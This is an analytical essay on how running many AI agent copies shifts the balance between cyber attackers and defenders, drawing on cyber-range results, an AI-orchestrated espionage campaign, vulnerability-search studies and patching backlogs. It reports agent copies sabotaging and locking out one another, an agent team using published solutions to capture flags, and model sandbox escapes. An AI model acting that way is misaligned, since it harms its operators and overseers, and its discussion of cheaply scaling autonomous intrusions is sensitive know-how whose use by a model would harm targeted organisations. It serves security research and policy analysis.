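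Copies of one model may therefore repeat one another's decisions as well as their searches, so if one makes a bad decision, many others probably will too. However, copies do not behave identically. PentesterLab also describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. Pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models. Anthropic expects agents in the wild to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and not all be the same model.

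This conflicts with the savings that Lin and colleagues found. Workers that start from the coordinator's session don't have to rediscover the plan, but they probably also have the same first ideas. An operator looking for unknown flaws has reason to start copies separately with different instructions, while one changing a single program has reason to start them from the same session.

### What this means for attackers and defenders

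None of these studies compared a team of attackers with a team of defenders. The command-line benchmark included some security tasks, but Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks per configuration and did not separate attack from defense. Any conclusion about the two sides has to be inferred from the kind of work each does.

Copies that scan separate targets need little coordination. A thousand copies can each take one website or program and share little more than a list of which copy has which target. This applies to both a criminal looking for victims and a company checking its own products.

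Changing shared code needs much more coordination. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), two coding models working together do worse than one alone. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a game, and the share of proposed changes accepted into the common version fell as the teams grew. It fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Defenders can likewise give each copy its own library to repair, but this doesn't work for a fix that changes how several libraries interact.

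Working out what happened in an intrusion is also hard to divide among copies. Each copy may read the records of different machines, and only one may see the clue that overturns the obvious explanation. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on business decisions with this structure, where the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong choice. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Defenders would do better to give all the evidence to one copy whenever it fits in that copy's memory.

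Defenders may also receive conflicting orders. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies began to sabotage one another. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking out the rest or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.

Attackers face similar coordination overhead once several copies work inside one network, since what one learns changes what the others should do. But an attacker who will accept any victim can drop a target that requires close teamwork and move to the next. Defenders can't walk away from an intrusion into their own network or a flaw in code that everyone shares.

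## Attacking many targets and breaking into one

An attacker can use extra AI copies for breadth, trying to break into more organisations, or for depth, working through the steps between a first foothold in one network and the data or control the attacker wants there. Copies can try a thousand organisations at once and hardly need to communicate. Inside a single network, most steps need something that an earlier step obtained, such as a password or a route to another machine, so extra copies often have to wait.

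### Trying many organisations

Attacking many targets largely avoids the problem of copies repeating one another. Two copies of a model may make the same guess about a server, but if they attack different companies, that guess can fail at one and work at the other.

An attack is worth attempting when the chance of success times the value of the victim exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If each attempt takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, only victims worth more than $100,000 are worth attacking. If an AI copy can make the attempt for $10, the threshold drops to $1,000, and many small firms become worth attacking. These numbers are invented, but $10 is realistic for a short attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes tests run with the security firm Irregular, reports that runs on AISI's hacking tasks cost about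 $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and that every run cost less than $60. Breaking into a real company usually takes more work than a test task.

Irregular argues in *Offense at Scale* that a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion because the few people with the necessary skills have more valuable targets. It calls this protection "attacker scarcity" and says that cheap attempts remove it. Irregular bases the argument on reasoning about costs and gives no count of small firms that attackers have newly targeted.

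An attacker with many possible targets should also use fewer tokens on each. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million. Using 50 million tokens on one target would then produce 0.3 successes on average, while splitting them evenly across 25 targets would produce 1.25. Making all 25 short attempts on the same target is much riskier, because the model may have no chance of breaking into it, however many times it tries.

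AISI and Irregular also measured the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget for each attempt grows, then rises because some long runs continue after a fatal mistake. An attacker who will accept any victim can stop each attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest, while one who wants to break into a particular bank may have to keep spending.

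Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best documented campaign of this kind. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into some of them. The law firm Paul Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, adds that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently.

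If the remaining 10 to 20 percent was human work that had to be done in sequence, Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup from extra copies to between five and ten times. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's percentage is a share of the operation, not of the hours worked, and several people could have supervised different targets. The copies also shared a weakness in that Anthropic could ban the accounts they ran through, which it did.

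More recent attackers depend less on a single AI company. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free tool that directs AI agents through most of an intrusion and works with models from many developers. The attackers the FBI studied mostly used cheap Chinese models. Since August 2026, criminals and other groups have used ARTEX against organisations around the world, and the FBI says it lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

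Breaking into one supplier can also give attackers access to many of its customers. According to the FBI alert of 13 November, attackers who compromised a cloud backup service gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The text reprinted six days later in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, so it is uncertain how many customers the attackers broke into.

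In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a clear increase in attacks of this kind since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Agents found neglected ones faster than people did, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. This suggests that broad attacks currently work best against organisations that have left ordinary weaknesses open, and the number of such organisations is limited.

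### Working through one network

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the attack. Some of the work inside a network divides well among AI copies. For example, ten copies can examine ten machines that are already within reach. But no copy can attack a machine it can't reach yet, or use a password that nobody has found.

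AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, from GPT-4o (August 2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. Progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps, and AISI saw no levelling off. Going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, which would mean at most about six more steps for a model that completes ten. On a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

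Longer tasks also need more compute. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week of work. This helps explain why no model finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens. A single run uses its tokens mostly in sequence, so a minimum number of tokens also sets a minimum time. Running more copies can't shorten that time, though faster chips and more efficient models can.

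Since then, models have completed whole attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed the industrial range in 3 of 10. In these attacks, running several copies mainly improves reliability. If each copy succeeds 3 times in 10, five independent copies would finish at least once 83 percent of the time, though none would finish much sooner.

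In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, a simulated research company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

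*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models had no human help and built or repaired their own tools.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it lacked security updates from September onward. One of Windows's built-in protections was off for technical reasons. Automated security software was running, but no people or AI agents responded to intrusions. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This removed steps from the start of the attack, which would probably have taken longer on the network as AISI designed it.

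GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs allow a rough estimate of how much extra copies speed up an attack on one network. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker who started all twelve together and stopped at the first success would have broken in about three times as fast as the median run, for roughly $600 instead of $168. Another set of twelve runs might give a somewhat different speedup. Against twelve separate networks, the same copies would have done nearly twelve times the work of one.

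Copies that divided the work might do better than copies that repeated it, but the little evidence available is discouraging. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a practice network of 15 machines containing 27 flags, hidden markers that prove the attacker got to a certain point. In about eight hours, a single agent captured 14 flags, and so did an agent that could start parallel helpers. A team whose members could message one another reached 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and only 14 of its flags were legitimate. These results are from the best run of each arrangement, so a modest gain could have been missed.

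A large network offers more parallel work because copies can examine different reachable machines, much as they can examine different companies on a list. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier multi-agent system, ARTEMIS, which outperformed nine of ten human testers on a university network of 8,000 machines. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of extra copies from the skill of the model.

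### Why attackers can usually tell what worked

Extra compute helps an agent only if the agent can tell progress from failure. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. An agent can see whether a program runs or crashes, but it can't see from a medical conversation whether its advice was good.

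Most steps of an attack give clear feedback. For example, a password either opens an account or doesn't. On Zero Energy, the agent had to recover a particular secret value, which it could recognise once found. Copies of an agent can therefore try many things in parallel and stop when one works, without a person reviewing each claim of success.

Staying hidden is much harder to check. An intruder seldom learns that an alarm has gone off, and by the time the defenders act, it may be too late to change course. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100 percent both on network attack exercises and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, it scored 52 percent, compared with Sol's 51. Weak feedback may be part of the reason, though Irregular's comparison doesn't test that.

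### What changes when someone is defending

AISI has acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added defensive software, but still nobody responded to alarms. The results therefore show how fast a model can move when nobody is trying to remove it.

Defenders would make extra copies riskier to use, because each copy creates activity that they might notice. Suppose every hour of one copy's work carries a 1 percent chance of discovery. A single GPT-6.2 Astra run of 15.4 hours would then have a 14 percent chance of being discovered. Twelve copies working for 5.3 hours each would finish sooner, but their combined 64 hours of activity would raise that chance to 47 percent. If the copies attack different companies instead, discovery at one does not immediately endanger the rest unless the companies share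 warnings.

According to Martin, the NCSC described current agents as noisy, meaning easy to notice, but warned that future tools might be quieter. Current agents also cope badly with some defenses. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) measured how well agents keep their access after a break-in. On its 128 tasks, turning on the systems' built-in security controls cut success by 13 to 30 percentage points, to between 5.5 and 13.3 percent. Agents often mistook a security refusal for an ordinary error and repeated almost the same command. Running more copies of such a model would mostly produce more refused commands for defenders to find.

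Few researchers have tested AI attackers against AI defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that develops security agents, did so on two simulated networks in one-hour sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked, and the table shows the results when it also defended.

| Defense | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | none |
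| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 | about $2 to $10 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 | $11 and $63 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 | 0 | $2.81 and $1.31 |

One agent with control of the whole network did as well as thirty separate ones, at about a fiftieth of the cost. It could run the same protective script on every machine at once, so the work was parallel even with only one agent. The perfect scores overstate how good the defense was, because on the larger network the defenders blocked incoming connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable, which a working business could not accept.

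Larger tests gave mixed results. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 contests of about six hours each, giving the defending agent a 30-minute head start. On a company network, the attacker gained a substantial hold in all ten contests and took over the defender's tool for managing machines in eight. On a military network, the defender held off the attacker or forced a stalemate in all ten. The network affected the outcome more than the choice of defending model did.

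The time limit may have contributed to the military result, since an unopposed attacker had needed about 48 cumulative hours on the military network, compared with four on the company network. Balassone and colleagues doubt that more time would have mattered, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans. If they are right, extra copies of the same model would probably have got stuck too.

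Detecting an intruder is also less decisive than the first-success formula suggests, because it stops an attack only if the defenders find and remove every foothold. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes tests in which human experts from the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two organisations at the same time. One security team caught the first malicious file and took affected machines offline within 2 to 20 minutes. The other never responded, and the testers read its email to check whether anyone had noticed them. The testers still gained full control of both organisations' Windows networks.

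Attackers also face a trade-off that predates AI agents. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) argued that gains in an operation's speed, intensity (the scale of its effects) or control (the attacker's ability to decide what happens and to whom) usually come at the expense of the other two. He studied five major disruptive operations in the Russia-Ukraine conflict and found that the trade-off limited all of them. NotPetya, for example, spread quickly and did enormous damage, but it went far beyond Ukraine.

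Extra copies improve an attacker's speed and reach, but a person supervising a thousand intrusions has less control over each. That may not bother a criminal who wants money from anyone, but it matters more to a state that wants to disable one power station without causing a wider crisis. AI could reduce this trade-off if copies can do the patient study of a target that used to take people months. Maschmeyer's cases are too old to show whether they can.

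Much of this evidence fits Lohn's reasons for thinking that attacks are slower than they look. His point about sequential stages is consistent with the Zero Energy runs, where a strong model still needed hours to get through the chain. He also saw a risk that failed attempts reveal an attacker's methods, and that risk grows with the number of attempts.

His point that intruders may have to use small models also has some experimental support. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a small model that can run on an organisation's own hardware. It captured 1 of 27 flags when attacking the practice network and none on the simulated ones. When defending, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on both networks in the table, but it failed on a more realistic company network, where the attacker took 11 of 13 machines. An attacker can avoid the small model by directing the intrusion from outside with a large one,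 as the agents did in these tests, but this requires a connection into the victim's network, which defenders can look for and cut.

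## How attackers and defenders search for the same software flaws

Attackers search for zero-days, and defenders search the same code for the same flaws. Extra AI instances speed up both searches, because the work divides easily and an instance can often check what it finds. Parallel speedup therefore gives neither side much advantage over the other at this stage. It matters more how many of the attacker's finds the defender has also found, because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has already fixed everywhere.

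### Two searches of the same code

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled how the attacker's stock of zero-days changes as both sides search harder. Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's software, and let one unit of effort turn up one flaw on average. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D, then:

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

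The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe use "defender" to mean everyone with an interest in fixing the software, taken together.

The formula rests on three assumptions. The flaws one side finds have no connection with those the other side finds. Developers add no new flaws during the search. And each side's finds rise in proportion to its effort until no flaws remain. With 1,000 flaws, the formula gives these numbers of zero-days:

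| Defender's effort | Attacker with equal effort | Attacker with a tenth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 |
| 500 | 250 | 25 |
| 900 | 90 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides spend 100 units, the defender has found only a tenth of the flaws, so the attacker keeps 90 of the 100 it finds. When both spend 500, the attacker finds five times as many flaws and keeps half of them. Beyond that point, the defender's growing coverage outweighs the additional flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term OD-scaling for this pattern, in which growth on both sides favors offense first and then defense.

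A smaller attacker has fewer zero-days, but its stock of them still peaks when the defender has found half the flaws. So even a defender with ten times the attacker's resources can lose ground for a while as both sides grow. In the table, the smaller attacker's stock rises from 9 to 25 before it falls.

Many attackers need only one flaw. If the software has N flaws and the defender has found D of them, an attacker needs N / (N − D) units of search to have one zero-day on average. With 1,000 flaws, that is 2 units if the defender has found 500, 10 if it has found 900, 100 if it has found 990 and 1,000 if it has found 999. The defender therefore gets most of its protection against these attackers from the last few percent of the search.

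Garfinkel and Dafoe show that four conditions are enough to produce the same rise and fall in other kinds of conflict:

- **Local defense superiority:** a defender who fully covers a point stops the attack there. For software, this means that a flaw both sides have found is no longer a zero-day.
- **Defensive saturation:** with enough effort, the defender can fully cover every point.
- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of effort, the attacker reaches points the defender has left open.
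- **Aggregative success:** the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

They doubt that missile defense meets the saturation condition, because interceptors miss and large numbers of them interfere with one another. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and a tenth of the interceptors miss. Then 10 of 100 missiles get through, or 100 of 1,000. Under these assumptions, growth on both sides always favors the attacker. Similarly, whether extra copies eventually favor defenders in the search for software flaws depends mainly on whether defenders can find nearly all the flaws.

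### How much the finds overlap

The result depends heavily on the model's first assumption, that the two sides' finds are unrelated. If both sides instead find flaws in exactly the same order, easiest first, the attacker has A − D zero-days when it has searched harder than the defender and none otherwise. With equal effort it never has any, compared with up to 250 in the original model.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought highly optimized automated tools might find more similar flaws than people working in their own ways. Adding this correlation to their model favored the defender, and they thought it could even cancel the attacker's early advantage. Copies on the same side waste compute when they find the same flaws, but a defender benefits when the attacker's copies find flaws the defender has already found.

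The older evidence pointed to very little overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders might not be reducing the attackers' supply of flaws at all. He used a US government database to study 1,391 flaws in widely used software. He reasoned that if searchers were using up a limited pool, they should find fewer flaws as a program ages.

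He saw little sign that the pool of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. For four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no statistically significant decline in the rate at which flaws were found. When he grouped flaws by the year developers introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Combining all the data, which exaggerated the decline, implied that half of a program's flaws would be found in about 2.5 years. He could not rule out that the pool was not shrinking at all.

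If the pool is that large, an attacker is unlikely to find the particular flaw that a defender has just found. But publishing a fix tells every attacker about it. Rescorla concluded that disclosure reduces the damage only if:

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

If attackers do a quarter as much damage while only they know of a flaw as they do after it is published, then finding and publishing the flaw reduces expected damage only if the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found it exceeds 80 percent. Rescorla's data suggested that the chance was far lower.

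Rescorla had no measure of how hard people were searching, so growing effort could have hidden a decline in the number of flaws left to find. His result also fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which the two sides rarely find the same flaws when each has found only a small share of them. The overlap becomes large only when the defender finds most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe designed the model to match Rescorla's conclusion at low effort and to show why it might fail at high effort.

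AI models have not yet produced the overlap that Garfinkel and Dafoe thought possible, at least when the models come from different developers. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo gave the same instructions and the same three open-source projects to Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. After Echo removed duplicates and false reports, 121 issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by a single model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

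By these counts, each model found about 48 issues on average, and any second model found only about 8 of those. If an attacker had used one of the three models and the defender had run the other two, the defender would have missed about 70 percent of the attacker's finds. But after testing, Echo rated only 26 percent of the issues high or critical, and Mitchell gives no separate overlap for those.

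Two scans by the same model overlap much more than scans by different models. Repeat scans in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* overlapped by 35 to 83 percent, while pairs of models in Echo's test overlapped by about 9 percent on the same measure. The two studies used different software and counting rules, but the gap is large and suggests that a defender gains most from overlap when the attacker uses the same model.

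Some experiments show more agreement between models. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce much of Mythos Preview's work on flaws that Anthropic had made public. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, cites a startup's claim that even small open models recognize several of those flaws. Both tests began with known flaws. Recognizing a known flaw is much easier than finding it among a million lines of code, so these results are weak evidence of how often two fresh searches would find the same flaws.

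A defender can find more flaws by running several models. In Echo's test, GLM-5.3 found confirmed issues that Mythos had missed. The search cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, so adding the two cheaper models raised the cost by only about a sixth. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so attackers can run the same search.

Attackers can also avoid overlap on purpose by searching code that defenders have neglected. For many open-source programs, public reports show which parts automated testing has reached, so someone looking for zero-days can start with the parts it has not reached.

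### Whether the flaws can run out

The model's other two assumptions determine whether saturation, the point at which defenders have found and fixed nearly every flaw, is possible at all.

If developers keep adding flaws, the number of flaws never falls to zero. Suppose developers add 50 a month and defenders find and fix a tenth of all flaws each month. The total settles at 500, because a tenth of 500 is 50. If defenders fix half the flaws each month, it settles at 100. More AI copies help the defender, but how much they help depends on how fast defenders find flaws compared with how fast developers add them, and AI agents that write more code may add more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected a decisive advantage for defense only if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones arrived.

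A more radical objection is that N may have no useful upper limit. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether flaws could be dense in the mathematical sense, meaning that there is always another between any two, as with fractions. Finding any number of flaws would then leave as many as before. Even so, the defender could win in practice if the remaining flaws cost more to find than attackers were willing to spend.

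Diminishing returns delay saturation but do not prevent it. Suppose each unit of effort finds one flaw at random, which the same side may have already found. After 1,000 units, a searcher has found 63 percent of the 1,000 flaws instead of all of them. With equal effort on both sides, the attacker's stock still peaks at 250, but it then falls slowly, to 233 at 1,000 units, 47 at 3,000 and 7 at 5,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that diminishing returns do not change the basic pattern.

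Real flaws also vary in how hard they are to find. Böhme and Falk, whose fuzzing data showed how much computing power it takes to find the last ones, give an example of how this affects attackers and defenders. Suppose Google stops finding new bugs with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five more critical bugs. They estimate that an attacker using the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

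Because each new bug takes more searching to find, the side that has searched further has an advantage. An attacker with a hundredth of the defender's machines needs about a hundred times as long to reach the same bugs, and by then the defender may have fixed them. But this assumes that both sides use the same method. Several practitioners told Böhme and Falk that a better fuzzer was worth more than extra machines. An attacker with a new method may find flaws that the defender's old method would never reach.

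There is disagreement about how close defenders are to saturation in practice. Epoch AI found that, after the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, 21 notable organizations published 142 percent more high- and critical-severity flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so part of the increase may be due to spending rather than a better model.

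The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview searched it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find there.

A co-author of that review later made a bolder estimate. Their best guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier tools have found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. Nobody had looked for flaws in most of that code before, and severe flaws are often easy to spot for anyone who reads the right lines. If the estimate is correct, later models could find at most about 43 severe flaws for every 100 already found.

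The best test would be to run a stronger model over code that Mythos Preview had already searched and count the severe flaws the stronger model found. A similar case is radare2, a tool of more than a million lines of code for analyzing compiled programs. Its maintainer had early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's security program, and fixed everything it found. In October 2026 he submitted the project to a free Anthropic scanner that uses a Mythos model. pancake (2026) writes in *Myths in R2Land* that he received 372 reports two weeks later and found no false alarms among them.

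The maintainer followed up those reports with several AI agents, which produced about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. The agents looked for each reported mistake elsewhere in the code, and one report could lead to four more bugs. The first AI search had clearly left many flaws in Radare2 unfound. However, the findings ranged from serious flaws to ways of making the program run out of memory, and some of the code may have changed between the scans. The case is also not a direct test of the 70 to 80 percent estimate, because the earlier search used OpenAI's tools.

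Other evidence suggests that many flaws remain. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* that Z.ai's GLM models found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. The flaws had been in the code for 26.6 years on average, and the oldest dated from 1981. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's November model is better at finding flaws than its predecessors.

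Echo's test allows a rough estimate of the total number of issues in three projects. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. The same method suggests about 300 issues in the three projects, of which the three models together found 121. The true number is higher if some flaws are hard for every model to find, and lower if each model specializes in different kinds of flaw. Either way, one scan by each of three strong models seems to have missed many issues.

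In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, the security startup AISLE agrees that the number of flaws is finite but says that current tools are nowhere near finding them all. It argues that each more capable model makes some previously undiscoverable flaws findable and reveals more beyond them. AISLE points out that continuous automated testing still finds flaws in the same programs after ten years. The company has a commercial interest in continued searching, but radare2 and curl both fit its account, in which a search can find everything one generation of tools is able to find while other flaws remain.

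Saturation may also come at different times for different kinds of flaw. Many errors in how a program handles memory make it crash or set off a checking tool, which confirms that the error is real. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave, rarely set off such tools, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). For example, a website might show one customer another customer's invoice without reporting an error. Copies searching for logic bugs have no quick way to tell a real bug from a plausible false report, so adding copies helps less. Defenders could nearly eliminate memory errors from a program and still leave attackers many logic bugs to find.

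### Searching before release

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round, in which the attacker's stock counts only after both sides have finished searching. But an attacker can use a zero-day as soon as it finds one. If both sides spend 100 units of effort a week, the equal-effort column of the table shows how the attacker's stock changes over time. The attacker has 90 zero-days after one week, 250 after five and 90 after nine. It has none after ten weeks, but it may have used its zero-days before then.

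Giving both sides ten times as many copies leaves the peak at 250 but shortens the contest from ten weeks to one. That helps the defender only if it can also fix flaws ten times as fast.

The contest changes much more if the developer searches the software before releasing it, while attackers can't see it. Suppose the developer finds and fixes 900 of the 1,000 flaws before release, and both sides then search at 100 units a week. Half a week later, 50 flaws remain unfixed. The attacker has searched enough to find 5 percent of the original 1,000 flaws, so it has found about 5 percent of those 50. The attacker's stock of zero-days peaks at two or three instead of 250.

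Fixing a flaw before release also avoids the drawback that worried Rescorla. No user has the flawed version, so nobody has to install a patch, and no public notice shows attackers where the flaw was. Developers can also check each change as they make it. Searching a few hundred new lines thoroughly takes far less work than searching a million old ones, though it can miss flaws that arise from how the new code interacts with the old.

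Companies have a similar advantage with internal software, because outsiders usually can't read its code. *AI thinks different* (Birchler, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called this representative of what AI searches are finding across the industry. Attackers can still probe these systems from outside, and can read the code if they steal it.

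Searching programs for flaws before release does nothing for software already in use. An attacker can keep a copy of a released program and scan it again with each better model, so developers have to do the same. Restricting the release of a new model, as with Mythos Preview, gives defenders some of the same head start on existing software, because they can search it with the model before attackers can. The head start lasts only until attackers have a model that can find the same flaws. By August, four months after the restricted release, Z.ai was reporting that its GLM models had found thousands of flaws, and anyone can now download GLM-5.3.

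## Confirming and fixing flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. But someone still has to confirm the flaw and fix the code, and in 2026 that work fell far behind the search. AI instances reported thousands of flaws, and maintainers fixed only a fraction of them.

### From report to release

A report begins as an AI model's claim that some code has a flaw. Somebody has to reproduce the problem, check whether anyone has already reported it, and judge how much damage an attacker could do with it. Then somebody writes a patch and tests that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. A maintainer approves the change and includes it in a release.

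For a single flaw, most of these steps have to happen in order, since a patch must be written before it can be tested. But different flaws can go through the steps at the same time, so there is work for many AI copies at most stages.

| Stage | What extra copies can do | What they wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Reproduce many candidates at once | A working test environment for each program |
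| Judging severity | Rate many flaws at once | Somebody who knows how people use the program |
| Writing a patch | Repair many flaws, or try several patches for one | Other patches to the same code |
| Testing | Run many tests at once | The slowest test |
| Approval | Prepare evidence for the reviewer | The reviewer |
| Release | Very little | The release date |

OpenAI followed this sequence on its own systems in an emergency sprint with more than 250 people. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, AI agents wrote all the patches, and the company closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Engineers rolled back 0.53 percent of the fixes. Setting up test environments was harder, because an agent can't reproduce a flaw in a service that won't start, and missing components made it difficult to tell a false alarm from a failed test. OpenAI began with selected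 services that it could run repeatedly, and agents reproduced 19.5 percent of the findings in running software.

The agents also identified 37 percent of the findings as duplicates, which are a drawback of running more searchers. In *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026), the login-software company Okta describes running four scanning procedures with two models over hundreds of code repositories. Different procedures tended to find different kinds of flaw, and Okta accepted duplicates and more sorting work to get that coverage.

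A person usually has to approve a fix before it is deployed. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, scans a company's own code and suggests fixes, but a human has to approve each one, SecurityWeek reports. Suppose AI copies write 900 patches in a day and a reviewer needs half an hour for each. One reviewer working 40 hours a week would take about 11 weeks, and ten reviewers would take a little over one. Adding copies would shorten the review time only if they made each patch quicker to review.

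### Project Glasswing

The largest public record of this bottleneck comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. About 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, and Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 6,202 candidate flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 and judged 1,587 to be real, 1,094 of them high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

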